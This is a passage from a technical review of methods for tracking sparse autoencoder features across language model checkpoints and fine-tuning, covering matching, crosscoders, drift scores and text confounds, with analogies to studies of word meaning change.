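| a | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| b | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Pairing each unit in turn with its best available partner gives a–x and then b–y, for a total similarity of 1.00. The Hungarian algorithm chooses a–y and b–x, for a total of 1.65. If a match requires a similarity of at least 0.5, b is counted as vanished under the simpler method and as surviving under the Hungarian algorithm. The Hungarian algorithm achieves the higher total by matching a to a unit that isn't its closest counterpart.

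Two measures of similarity are common. *Activation correlation* runs the same tokens through both checkpoints and correlates the activations of unit u at A with those of unit v at B:

r(u, v) = Σ (a_u − ā_u)(a_v − ā_v) / √[Σ (a_u − ā_u)² · Σ (a_v − ā_v)²]

*Decoder cosine* is the cosine of the angle between the two units' decoder directions. It is meaningful across checkpoints only if their axes agree. Correlation doesn't require matching axes because it compares one number per token from each unit.

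The choice of matching method limits what a study can find. If features are matched by correlation, those with similar triggers are paired. A feature whose triggers have changed completely will have no match, and the study will record that one feature disappeared and another appeared, instead of a change of meaning. Matching by decoder cosine has the same problem with a feature that has been re-encoded in a new direction. The similarity measure used for matching is therefore a poor measure of drift in the matched features.

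Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, used correlation to follow features through the training of two small Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters. They chose seven checkpoints from step 0 to step 143,000 and four layers in each model, and trained a separate TopK SAE for every combination, or 28 per model. They recorded each unit's activations at 20,000 token positions, used the Hungarian algorithm to match units between neighbouring checkpoints, and accepted matches with a correlation of at least 0.5. They treated each chain of accepted matches as the history of one feature.

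Most of the turnover came early. The rate at which new features appeared fell about fortyfold in the first 1% of training. Features that fired broadly were much more likely to survive from step 1,000 to the end. In the smaller model, 43% of the broadest quarter of features survived, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. In the larger model, the figures were 38% and 0.4%.

Stecher and colleagues then selected the features that lasted through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. There were 51 in the smaller model and 49 in the larger. Removing all 49 at once from the larger model raised its next-token loss by 0.52, compared with 0.14 for shorter-lived features that were similarly broad. The difference was in the same direction in the smaller model, 0.90 against 0.57, but the error ranges overlapped. Removing the smaller model's 32 long-lived features with readable labels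 changed its loss by about 0.001. Almost all of the increase came from the other 19, which had no clear label and many of which responded to fragments of characters, so a long-lived feature evidently doesn't have to represent something a person would want to monitor.

They also report that firing patterns settled early, while decoder directions kept changing for most of training, much as Xu and colleagues found. But the method favours that result, because a feature entered the long-lived group only if its firing pattern stayed correlated from one checkpoint to the next, with no similar requirement for its direction. Decoder cosines would also fall if the axes rotated between checkpoints, even if no feature changed relative to the others.

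The study covers only features that counted as alive, meaning those that fired on at least 0.5% of the sampled tokens. A detector for home addresses would probably never fire that often.

### Two SAEs of the same model disagree

Interpreting a missing match as a death assumes that a new SAE would have found the feature if it had still been there. Often it would not. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations from one of Google's Gemini models, which turns texts into vectors. The two SAEs in each pair differed only in the *seed*, the number that sets their random starting values. Peng and colleagues counted a match when two directions had a cosine of at least 0.7:

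| Units in each SAE | Units with a match in the other SAE |
|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% |

The model was the same in every pair, so none of the unmatched features had vanished. A researcher who assumed that every unmatched feature had vanished would wrongly report the loss of nearly half the features in the widest dictionaries.

Chaining matches makes this worse. Getting from step 1,000 to step 143,000 in Stecher and colleagues' study takes five successive matches. If each unit had an independent 54.5% chance of being found in each match, only about 5% would survive all five, even in a model that never changed. At 87.0%, about half would. Real chains should lose fewer units than this because the same units tend to fail repeatedly.

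The gap in survival between 43% and 0.6% may partly reflect how reliably SAEs find broad and narrow features, rather than how long the model keeps them. Peng and colleagues argue that an SAE of limited size recovers the most common features first, and they found that units that fire more often are more likely to reappear in larger dictionaries. Stecher and colleagues list a replication with independently initialised SAEs among their robustness checks. Calculating the match rate between two seeds at the same checkpoint, separately for broad and narrow features, would distinguish the two explanations.

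The training texts also affect which directions an SAE learns. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of equal size on different collections of text and found that the SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Anyone comparing checkpoints with separate SAEs should therefore train the SAEs on the same texts.

A match rate from one study doesn't carry over to another. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 65.7% to 83.5% of units matched across seeds when the SAE allowed 64 or 128 active units per token. With 256 active units, the rate was between 1.0% and 4.4%. Most units in those SAEs never fired, but excluding them didn't eliminate the gap, and adjusting the cosine threshold raised the rate only to about 15%.

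Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the units that fail to reappear. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 units, on one layer of GPT-2. For each unit in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a unit whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52% of the units had a counterpart in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% had one in at most 5% of them. The unstable units fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing them harmed the model's predictions much less. Their labels mostly described surface patterns such as substrings and punctuation. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the units were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

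Individual unstable units rarely reappeared from one seed to the next, but together they spanned a similar region of activation space each time. For example, many concepts might lie in a single plane, with room in the dictionary for only a few directions to describe it. One SAE might place its directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and another at 30, 90 and 150. Both cover the plane, but no direction in one is closer than 30 degrees to a direction in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 known features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly on every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

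When a group of units seems to have been replaced between checkpoints, the new units may just be different directions spanning the same subspace. One test is to measure how much of each new direction lies within the space the old group spanned, and compare that with the overlap expected by chance. In GPT-2, the unstable units spanned roughly 60% of the available dimensions, so a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a subspace of that size.

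A readable label doesn't prove a feature is real. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable units disappeared, but automatic labelling could still score well on those that remained.

### Matched units that act differently

A match can also be wrong. Two units may add nearly the same direction to the activations but on different inputs, and the cosine similarity between their decoder vectors would not show the difference.

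*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a stricter rule that also considers the encoder, the part of the SAE that determines when a unit fires. It runs the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions, and accepts a pair only if both runs choose it and both cosine similarities exceed 0.7. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) supports this rule theoretically. Under its assumptions, the two matchings almost certainly agree once the SAEs are trained on enough data, so a disagreement suggests that the pair is unreliable.

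Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched units from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different seeds have similar effects on a model's output. The models were DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into vectors. Li matched units by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, removed one unit's contribution from one layer, and recorded how the model's output changed. Li then did the same with the matched unit from the other SAE. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was no more than half the size of the first change.

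The pass rates were 12%, 41% and 70% in three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size. When Li shuffled the matches at random, none of the 4,608 pairs passed, so matching was far better than chance. Requiring both cosines to exceed 0.7 raised the pass rate to between 59% and 89%.

Running the rest of the model for every pair is slow, so Li also compared what the two units add at the layer itself. Let c be their decoder cosine, ρ the cosine between their lists of activations, and r the overall strength of the second unit's activations divided by that of the first. The squared difference between the two contributions, relative to the size of the first, is

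1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Li predicted a pass when this was at most 0.25. On the first set of test images, the prediction was wrong for at most 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each of the three combinations.

The formula shows that the customary threshold of 0.7 is loose. For given values of c and ρ, the error is smallest when r equals cρ, where it is 1 − (cρ)². For that error to be 0.25 or less, cρ must be at least 0.87, which two units with a decoder cosine of 0.7 can't reach even if they fire on exactly the same inputs. A threshold of 0.7 may be enough to say that two SAEs found related directions, but it is too low to assume that one unit can replace the other in a monitor.

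Li compared SAEs of one unchanged model. Between checkpoints, the later layers may also differ, so two units could make the same contribution but lead to different outputs. It therefore makes sense to compare the contributions at the layer, in common coordinates, and to test their effects on the output separately.

### Training one dictionary on both checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids matching because it learns both models' features jointly, as Temporal Referencing does for words from different decades. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in 2024. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, give the version for any number of checkpoints. Each checkpoint c has its own encoder and decoder weights, but every unit has a single activation, which the encoders compute together:

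f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c h_c + b)

ĥ_c = Σ_j f_j d_j^c + b_c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector d_j^c is unit j's direction in checkpoint c. Training minimises the reconstruction errors of all the checkpoints plus a sparsity penalty,

Σ_c ‖h_c − ĥ_c‖² + λ Σ_j f_j Σ_c ‖d_j^c‖.

Unit j of the crosscoder is the same unit in every checkpoint, but its direction can differ between them. The researcher needs activations from all the checkpoints on the same texts. The crosscoder has no weights for a later checkpoint, so adding one usually means retraining.

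The length of a unit's direction in each model indicates how much that model uses it. For two models A and B, the *relative decoder norm* is

R_j = ‖d_j^B‖ / (‖d_j^A‖ + ‖d_j^B‖).

R_j is near 0.5 for a unit that both models use, near 1 for a unit exclusive to B and near 0 for a unit exclusive to A. Published cut-offs need care because the formula has more than one version. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, divide by the longer of the two lengths instead of their sum and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. They call a unit exclusive above 0.9, which means its direction in one model is less than a fifth as long as in the other. This cut-off is equivalent to an R_j of 0.83.

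### How a shared feature comes to look exclusive

A direction of length zero in A suggests that A lacks the feature. Minder and colleagues showed that the sparsity penalty can produce the same zero when both models have it. They call one way this happens *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a concept is present with strength s in one of the models, and hold the unit's activation at f. Training then chooses the length d that minimises

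(s − d)²f² + λfd,

which gives d = s − λ/(2f), or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.6 and f = 1, the penalty takes 0.3 off every length. A concept with strength 1.0 in the fine-tuned model and 0.25 in its parent ends up with lengths of 0.7 and 0. The crosscoder reports a feature exclusive to the fine-tuned model, although fine-tuning only made an existing feature stronger.

The other way is *latent decoupling*, in which the crosscoder uses different units to represent one concept in the two models. A shared unit with directions of length 1 in both models incurs a penalty of f × (1 + 1) = 2f. Two exclusive units, one for each model, incur f + f, also 2f. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared unit, and the crosscoder can end up with one feature that seems to have vanished and another that seems to have appeared.

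To catch both errors, Minder and colleagues developed a test called *Latent Scaling*. It takes a supposedly exclusive unit's direction in the fine-tuned model and finds the multiple β of the unit's contribution that best fits the parent's activations:

β_parent = argmin_β Σ ‖β f_j d_j^tuned − h_parent‖²

It then does the same for the fine-tuned model's activations and divides the first result by the second. A ratio near 0 is evidence that the feature is exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. Applying the test separately to the parent's reconstruction and its reconstruction error shows which problem occurred. The missing feature is in the error after complete shrinkage, but in the reconstruction after decoupling, because other units have supplied it.

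The study compared activations from a middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. With the standard crosscoder, 3,176 units appeared exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the test.

The remedy was a *BatchTopK* crosscoder, which enforces sparsity without penalizing the length of the directions. It ranks units across a batch of inputs by activation times total decoder length and keeps a fixed number of the highest. This method does not push weak directions to zero, and two units that represent one concept now take up two of the limited places. Most of the units that this crosscoder labelled exclusive to the chat model passed the test, including units for questions about the model's own feelings, false statements by the user, and several reasons to refuse a request.

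Minder and colleagues also checked whether the exclusive units accounted for the chat model's behaviour. They added the contributions of selected units to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's own. Of the 3,176 units with the most chat-specific decoder norms in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of a response, and the bottom half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, ranking by decoder norm didn't identify the important units. All the units together closed 78% of the gap in both crosscoders, so the standard one had captured the difference between the models about as well.

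### Reserving units for each model

The opposite error is also possible, because training rewards a unit for helping to reconstruct both models, which makes exclusive features harder to learn. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found that exclusive features appeared later in training than shared ones. In their comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which come from different developers, even the 500 units most biased towards Llama had an average relative decoder norm of only 0.89.

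Their alternative, the *dedicated-feature crosscoder*, divides the dictionary in advance into units for A, units for B and shared units. A's units have no decoder weights for B, so B's reconstruction error can't pull them towards shared features. On artificial data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive, it recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder but usually also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the extra false positives acceptable in a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. Comparing Llama and Qwen, they found a Qwen unit that controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama unit for American exceptionalism.

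The trade is less attractive for comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version. The researcher has to decide how many units to reserve before knowing how many differences there are, and a light update may create only a few. The remaining reserved units will still learn something in training, probably shared features. Tests with deliberately planted changes would show how serious this problem is, and researchers have run such tests on another variant, Delta-Crosscoder.

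### Following features through pretraining

Bayazit and colleagues used crosscoders to study how models learn grammar. They chose checkpoints around sudden changes in accuracy and in the activations. In Pythia 1B, for example, accuracy on a test of subject–verb agreement rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 units on groups of two or three checkpoints. Replacing the activations with the crosscoders' reconstructions usually raised the next-token loss by less than 0.2, even at early checkpoints.

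The relative decoder norm shows where a unit is present but not whether the model needs it for a particular task. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimated each unit's *indirect effect* (IE), which is how much the model's preference for the correct verb would weaken if the unit were set to zero. A unit's *relative indirect effect* at checkpoint c is its share of the total:

RelIE_c = |IE_c| / Σ_k |IE_k|, summing over all the checkpoints k

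A unit for prepositions in Pythia 1B had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, so nearly all of its effect came late. A unit for *man* had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. These shares suggest that the model used this unit, stopped, and started again, though another unit may have had the same role in between. The shares don't measure how large the effects were, and because the formula ignores signs, a unit that went from helping to hurting would look stable.

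### When a moved feature looks new

Barez and colleagues warn that a rotated feature can be mistaken for a new one. The warning applies to frozen dictionaries, where the feature's signal may show up in other units or in the reconstruction error, and to separate SAEs whose features are matched by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors.

A crosscoder can handle a simple rotation, because a unit may have different directions in the two models. It has more difficulty with a change in triggers, because each unit has one activation shared by both models. For example, Xu and colleagues' *firm* unit narrowed to companies. A crosscoder might represent this change with two units, one shared by both checkpoints for companies and one exclusive to the early checkpoint for the other senses. The output would not show that the two were once a single feature. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that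 their method can't distinguish new features from existing ones whose activation patterns have shifted.

Latent Scaling doesn't solve this, because it searches the parent's activations only for the direction the feature has in the fine-tuned model. If the parent stores the same concept in a different direction, the search finds little, and the method wrongly labels the feature as exclusive to the fine-tuned model.

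A researcher who finds an apparently new feature should therefore look among the features that disappeared for one whose activations correlate with it, or whose direction the fitted rotation maps onto the new feature's. Jiralerspong and Bricken use another test that doesn't depend on the crosscoder. They fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, use it to translate the feature's direction, and steer each model with its own version of the direction. If the outputs change in the same way, the second model probably already had the feature, or at least the means to act on it.

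### Choosing a procedure

| Question | Suitable procedure | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Has a known feature become stronger or weaker after a small update? | Frozen dictionary, after checking the FVU | A rotated feature seems to fade |
| Has a known feature acquired new triggers? | Frozen dictionary, after checking the FVU | A new concept activates an old unit |
| Has a feature kept its triggers but changed direction? | New SAE for each checkpoint, matched by activation correlation, with directions compared in common coordinates | The second SAE misses a feature that is still there |
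| Has fine-tuning added or removed features? | BatchTopK crosscoder, followed by Latent Scaling | A feature that moved seems new |
| What does one model have that an unrelated model lacks? | Dedicated-feature crosscoder | Shared features fill the reserved units |
| When in training did a model start using a feature for a task? | Crosscoder on several checkpoints, with relative indirect effects | Another unit takes over the same work |

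## Telling changed meaning from changed direction, strength or use

After finding the same feature at two checkpoints, a researcher can measure how much it changed by comparing its direction, the texts that activate it, or its influence on the output. These measures often disagree. A feature's meaning consists of what activates it and how it affects the output, so a comparison of directions alone can show a large difference when the meaning is the same and a small difference when the meaning has changed.

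### The scores

Let φ_A and φ_B be the feature's directions in common coordinates, and let a_A(x) and a_B(x) be its activations on the same text x.

*Cosine distance* is 1 − cos(φ_A, φ_B). It is the usual score for words.

*Neighbour overlap* takes the k items closest to the feature at each checkpoint, N_A and N_B, and divides the number on both lists by the number on either:

J = |N_A ∩ N_B| / |N_A ∪ N_B|

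For a word, the items are other words, while for a feature they can be the directions of other features or the texts that activate it most strongly. The texts are usually more informative because they show what activates the feature.

*Activation correlation* is the correlation between a_A(x) and a_B(x) over many texts. It doesn't change if all the activations double, and it reveals little about features that the researcher already matched by correlation.

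Two simpler scores measure strength and use:

change in mean activation = mean of a_B(x) − mean of a_A(x)

change in firing frequency = share of texts with a_B(x) > 0 − share with a_A(x) > 0

The last score is the *change in effect*. Choose some measure y of the model's output, such as how likely it is to refuse a request. *Ablating* a feature means subtracting its contribution from the activations. Its effect at checkpoint c is the average difference that ablation makes,

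E_c = average of [y_c(x) − y_c(x with the feature ablated)],

and the score is E_B − E_A. The steering version adds the same multiple of each checkpoint's own direction and compares how much y changes.

### What each score responds to

Suppose a feature responds to home addresses, and a researcher tests it on eight texts. Texts 1 and 2 contain full addresses, 3 and 4 contain partial addresses, 5 and 6 are recipes, and 7 and 8 are weather reports. At checkpoint A, the feature's activation is 2 on texts 1 and 2 and 0 on the rest. Each unit of activation adds one point to the model's score for refusing to repeat the text. The mean activation and the average effect on the refusal score are therefore both 0.5, and the firing frequency is 25%.

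| Case | Activations at B | Cosine distance | Overlap of top two texts | Correlation | Change in mean | Change in frequency | Change in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure rotation by 90° | 2 2 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubled strength | 4 4 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Wider use | 2 2 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.87 | +0.25 | +25 points | +0.25 |
| Swapped meaning | 0 0 0 0 2 2 0 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
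| Lost effect | 2 2 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the rotation case, the later layers have rotated too, so they respond to the feature as before. Cosine distance reaches 1 in this case but stays at 0 in the two cases where the meaning clearly changed. With a frozen dictionary, the distance would be 0 in every case.

The swapped feature now responds to recipes, but it fires as often and as strongly as before, with the same average effect. Only the two scores that compare individual texts detect the change. The model used to refuse to repeat addresses and now refuses to repeat recipes, but averaging hides this difference, so it is worth calculating the effect separately for each kind of text.

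The wider-use case is ambiguous. If texts 3 and 4 contain partial addresses, the feature has the same meaning and has become more sensitive. If they contain phone numbers, it has acquired a new trigger. Every number in the row would be the same in both cases, so somebody has to read the texts to tell which it is. The test set also has to include the new trigger, since without recipes the swapped feature would look dead.

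### Global and local change in words

Linguists also found that two reasonable scores can rank the same words differently. They distinguish *linguistic drift* from *cultural shift*. Kutuzov and colleagues describe linguistic drift as slow, regular change in a word's core meaning, while cultural shift is a change in the word's associations. *Cultural Shift or Linguistic Drift?* (Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2016) tested whether different scores pick up these two kinds of change.

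Their global measure was the cosine distance between a word's vectors in two decades. For the local measure, they took the word's 25 nearest neighbours in each decade and combined the lists. They then described the word in each decade by its similarities to everything on the combined list,

s(j) = cos(w, w_j) for every neighbour j,

and calculated the cosine distance between the two descriptions. Rotating the space doesn't affect the local measure, whereas the global one depends on the quality of the Procrustes fit.

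Between the 1850s and the 1990s, *actually*, *must* and *promise* changed more by the global measure than by the local one. *Promise* extended from "I promise to pay you" to "the day promised to be lovely". *Gay*, *virus* and *cell* changed more by the local measure, as *virus* came to be used for computers and *cell* for phones. Hamilton and colleagues chose these six words because their histories were already known. In a larger test in English, French and German, the local measure consistently assigned relatively more change to nouns than the global measure did. This supports their interpretation only indirectly, since they used nouns as a stand-in for cultural shift and verbs for linguistic drift.

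The same contrast can arise with features. If an update turned a whole family of refusal features by 30 degrees together, each would have a global distance of 0.13, but its similarities to the rest of the family would not change. A high global score with a low local one therefore suggests that the feature moved along with its neighbours, so it makes sense to investigate the whole family.

### Vectors that move while their structure stays

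Token embeddings, the vectors a language model assigns to tokens before any layer processes them, keep moving long after their arrangement has settled. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, tracked them through training in two open models, using 153 checkpoints of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B. At each checkpoint they correlated the distances between embeddings with human ratings of word similarity and with grammatical categories. Most of these correlations peaked or levelled off by about 15% of the way through training, when the embeddings were still far from their final positions.

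Some of the later movement involved meaning. The word pairs that moved closest together during the last 85% of training were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals, and Papadimitriou and Prince suggest that this reflects the model learning what the nouns mean. Individual words can change even when the average over the vocabulary is stable.

Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, found a similar contrast in networks that learn one task after another. They trained an image classifier on 20 tasks in sequence, mixing in stored examples from earlier tasks so that it would not forget them. After each task, they ran the same test images from the first task through the network. The classifier continued to perform well on that task while its activation vectors drifted steadily away from their original values. The similarities between images,

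G(x, x′) = cos(h(x), h(x′)),

were much more stable than the vectors. In a second experiment, a recurrent network learned 18 simple cognitive tasks. Its accuracy stayed at or above 0.95 in nearly all cases, but the correlation between its activity patterns at the most distant checkpoints fell to 0.59.

These were not language models, and the stability of G is evidence only about the overall arrangement. If 10 of 1,000 test texts contain a concept, only about 2% of the pairs of texts include one of them, so the model's representation of that concept could change completely and barely affect the average. A researcher can check a particular feature by comparing the similarities that involve its own examples.

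Another approach is to measure changes in direction, spread and length separately. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) summarise a concept by the average direction of the activations on examples of it, their spread around that direction, and the range of their lengths. They applied this to Qwen2-VL, a model that processes images and text, while training it to answer questions about pictures with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. In the final layer, the average direction of the visual concepts moved by a cosine distance of about 0.026, while their spread hardly changed. The concepts moved little in earlier layers.

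A movement of 0.026 is small. Tang and colleagues calculated a concept's direction twice in an unchanged model, using separate samples of 50 images, and the two directions were 0.0141 apart on average across several models. That is a rough estimate of the noise, though using the same images at both checkpoints would cancel much of it. A bigger problem is that the measurements barely distinguished one visual concept from another. In a test on Qwen2-VL's language layers with equal numbers of images with and without a concept, only 50.7% of the images that fell in the concept's region contained it. Much of the 0.026 may therefore be a general movement of all image activations.

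Changes in spread also need careful interpretation, because Tang and colleagues define spread by the single example farthest from the average direction. After they trained a text model on mathematics, the spread of the concept *minute* fell by 16%, from 0.711 to 0.594, which they interpret as the concept becoming sharper. But in a separate test, leaving out the farthest 5% of examples reduced the spread by 17% to 29% on average, so a few unusual uses of *minute* could explain the whole change.

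### How a threshold flips a feature

The largest disagreement between scores is the one that Chopra found in Gemma 3 1B between the raw activations and the outputs of a frozen dictionary, which had 262,144 units. These are the average cosine similarities with the original model at the end of training:

| Training task | Raw, layer 7 | Raw, layer 22 | SAE outputs, layer 7 | SAE outputs, layer 22 |
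|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The two scores rank the tasks in different orders. At layer 22, learning to call tools changed the raw activations more than learning to refuse did, but it changed the SAE outputs much less. The tool-calling figures are less certain because they come from only 50 training examples and 13 test examples.

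The SAE outputs can fall so far because a unit outputs its weighted sum of the activations only if that sum exceeds a threshold. Suppose three units have a threshold of 1, and fine-tuning shifts two of their sums by 0.1:

| Unit | Sum before | Sum after | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| b | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0 |
| c | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 |

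The sums before and after have a cosine similarity of 0.998, but the outputs have a similarity of only 0.78. Unit b has switched off and unit c has switched on, which Chopra calls a *flip*.

Neither flip shows that a unit's meaning has changed. Suppose b responds to questions about medicines, and the text in the table was a borderline case. On a clear question about a dosage, b's sum might have gone from 3.0 to 2.9, and on a recipe from 0.2 to 0.1. Unit b would still rank the three texts in the same order and fire on the dosage question.

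The outputs would also be the same if b's sum had fallen from 1.05 to 0 and c's had risen from 0 to 1.05, which would be large changes that could well reflect new triggers. A similarity of 0.78 or 0.557 can't distinguish the two situations, but the sums can. A researcher who finds many flips should therefore check how far each flipped unit's sum moved and whether the unit still fires on its clearest examples.

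The raw figure can also mislead in the opposite way. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.960 differ by about 28% of their length, which is enough for a few features to have changed substantially.

Chopra also looked at which features flipped, by finding the main directions in which fine-tuning moved the activations, pushing the original activations a typical distance along each one, and counting the flips. Chopra reports 30 flipped features in the early layer and 10 in the late layer after safety training, and concludes that safety training is unusual in affecting early layers most. But for each direction that caused an unusual number of flips, the method kept the ten most frequently flipped features. Safety training had three such directions in the early layer and one in the late layer, so the totals of 30 and 10 reflect the number of directions and are weak evidence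 of how many features flipped.

### Removing the features that shifted

Ablation can test whether the features that changed most also matter to the model. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* describes such a test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 817 worked mathematics problems. The researchers ranked the units of a frozen dictionary by how much their activations had changed, and the top 100 accounted for 25% of the total change. When they set the highest-ranked units to zero, accuracy on mathematics fell rapidly, while zeroing randomly chosen units left most of the model's ability intact.

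This is good evidence that the shifted units support mathematics, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning changed what they mean. Units strongly active on mathematical text have the most room to change, and they would probably matter even if they had not changed. Randomly chosen units are mostly inactive on that text, so removing them does little. A fairer control would remove units equally active on mathematical text but hardly shifted.

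Du and colleagues used steering, which comes closer to testing whether an effect has changed. Their model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and their reward required both a correct answer and a particular format, such as enclosing the answer in tags. They took the directions of the units that had grown stronger during training and added them to the activations of the original, untrained model:

| Model | Answers in the required format | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format |
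|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.2% | 5.0% | 27.5% |
| Original with steering | 60.0% | 19.2% | 33.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.3% | 17.5% | 30.8% |

The large differences in the last column concern format, and the small ones are within the margin of error. Steering worked on the original model, so these directions could already produce formatted answers before training. That fits the second row of the toy table, where the feature becomes stronger but each unit of activation has the same effect as before.

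Du and colleagues also identified a set of units for arithmetic. Ablating these units from the trained model lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 35.8% to 24.2%, while ablating a set of formatting units made almost no difference. But activating the arithmetic units in the original model recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 percentage points that training added under that test's conditions. The units are necessary for the trained model's performance but far from sufficient to reproduce it. To find out whether the units' effect changed, a researcher would have to compare the same intervention in both models on the same problems.

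### When the text changes instead of the model

All of these comparisons assume that the text is the same at both checkpoints. Historical linguists can't arrange this, so words can end up on their lists of changed words because the mix of texts changed. Besides *romance* and *male*, the doubtful entries on the lists of Hamilton and colleagues included *special* and *cover*, which appeared because of the same book-cover advertisements that had put *romance* there. These lists came from fiction alone. Scientific terms had dominated an earlier list, drawn from books of all kinds, because the mix of books in the collection had changed.

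Reinforcement learning creates the same problem in language models because it changes what they write. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the share of answers in the required format rose from 9.2% to 53.3%. A feature that fires on every correctly formatted answer and nothing else would therefore fire in almost six times as many answers after training, even though its meaning had not changed.

Du and colleagues avoided this problem in their main drift score by using the same prompts at every checkpoint and measuring at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The score still doesn't isolate meaning, because the activations at that token may already reflect how the model is about to begin its answer. It also misses a lot of what the model represents, since the dictionary left about half of the variance in the activations unexplained at every checkpoint.

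The text confound affects how Du and colleagues interpreted the units. They named each unit from the generated tokens on which it fired most strongly, so the names depend partly on what each model wrote. They also report that the arithmetic units stay active throughout the trained model's answers but fade during the original model's answers. This could be because the models compute differently, or because the original model writes less arithmetic towards the end of its answers.

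*SAE as a Crystal Ball* gives an example of activations changing without any change to the model. The study added worked solutions to the original model's prompt and recorded which units' activations changed most. Of the top 100, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most after fine-tuning. Adding the solutions left the weights unchanged, so it could not have given any unit a new meaning.

The remedy is to run identical text through both checkpoints and record the activations at each token, without letting either model write its own continuation. The text should include answers written by each model, because a new trigger may occur only in the updated model's writing. One of Du and colleagues' longer training runs illustrates why this matters. On its training prompts, the average answer shrank from 205 tokens to 9. Suppose a feature fires once per answer, on the tag that marks the result.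 Its firing frequencies would be:

| | Text written by the original model | Text written by the updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model reads it | 0.5% | 11% |
| Updated model reads it | 0.5% | 11% |

If each model is tested only on its own answers, the feature appears to fire 23 times as often after training. But the two figures in each column are the same, so the whole difference comes from the text. If they had differed, the model itself would have changed how it processes that text.

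One column can also show a change in the model that the other doesn't. The original model may never have produced anything like the updated model's nine-token answers, and its features may respond oddly to them. It is therefore better to report the columns separately than to average them, and to add a third column for ordinary text that neither model wrote. A difference that appears in all three is unlikely to depend on one model's style of writing. If a difference appears only in the updated model's text, the next step is to read the passages where the activations differ, since they may contain a new trigger or just an unfamiliar format.

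## Why rare features seem to drift most

Even when both checkpoints are run on identical text, a feature's score is less reliable when it is based on fewer examples. Some features fire on one token in a hundred and others on one in ten thousand, so a test set contains far more examples of common features than of rare ones. Because a distance can't be negative, noise in it doesn't average out to zero, and a feature with few examples tends to look as if it has moved. Historical linguists ran into the same problem with rare words after proposing general laws about which words change fastest.

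### Three proposed laws

Hamilton and colleagues proposed two laws based on their collections in four languages. According to the *law of conformity*, frequent words change more slowly than rare ones. According to the *law of innovation*, words with more senses change faster than other words of the same frequency.

They measured a word's rate of change by the cosine distance between its vectors in consecutive decades, using only words that occurred more than 500 times in both. They took the logarithm of each distance, rescaled the results to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and fitted the regression

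Δ(w, t) = β_f log f(w, t) + β_d log d(w, t) + β_t + z_w + ε.

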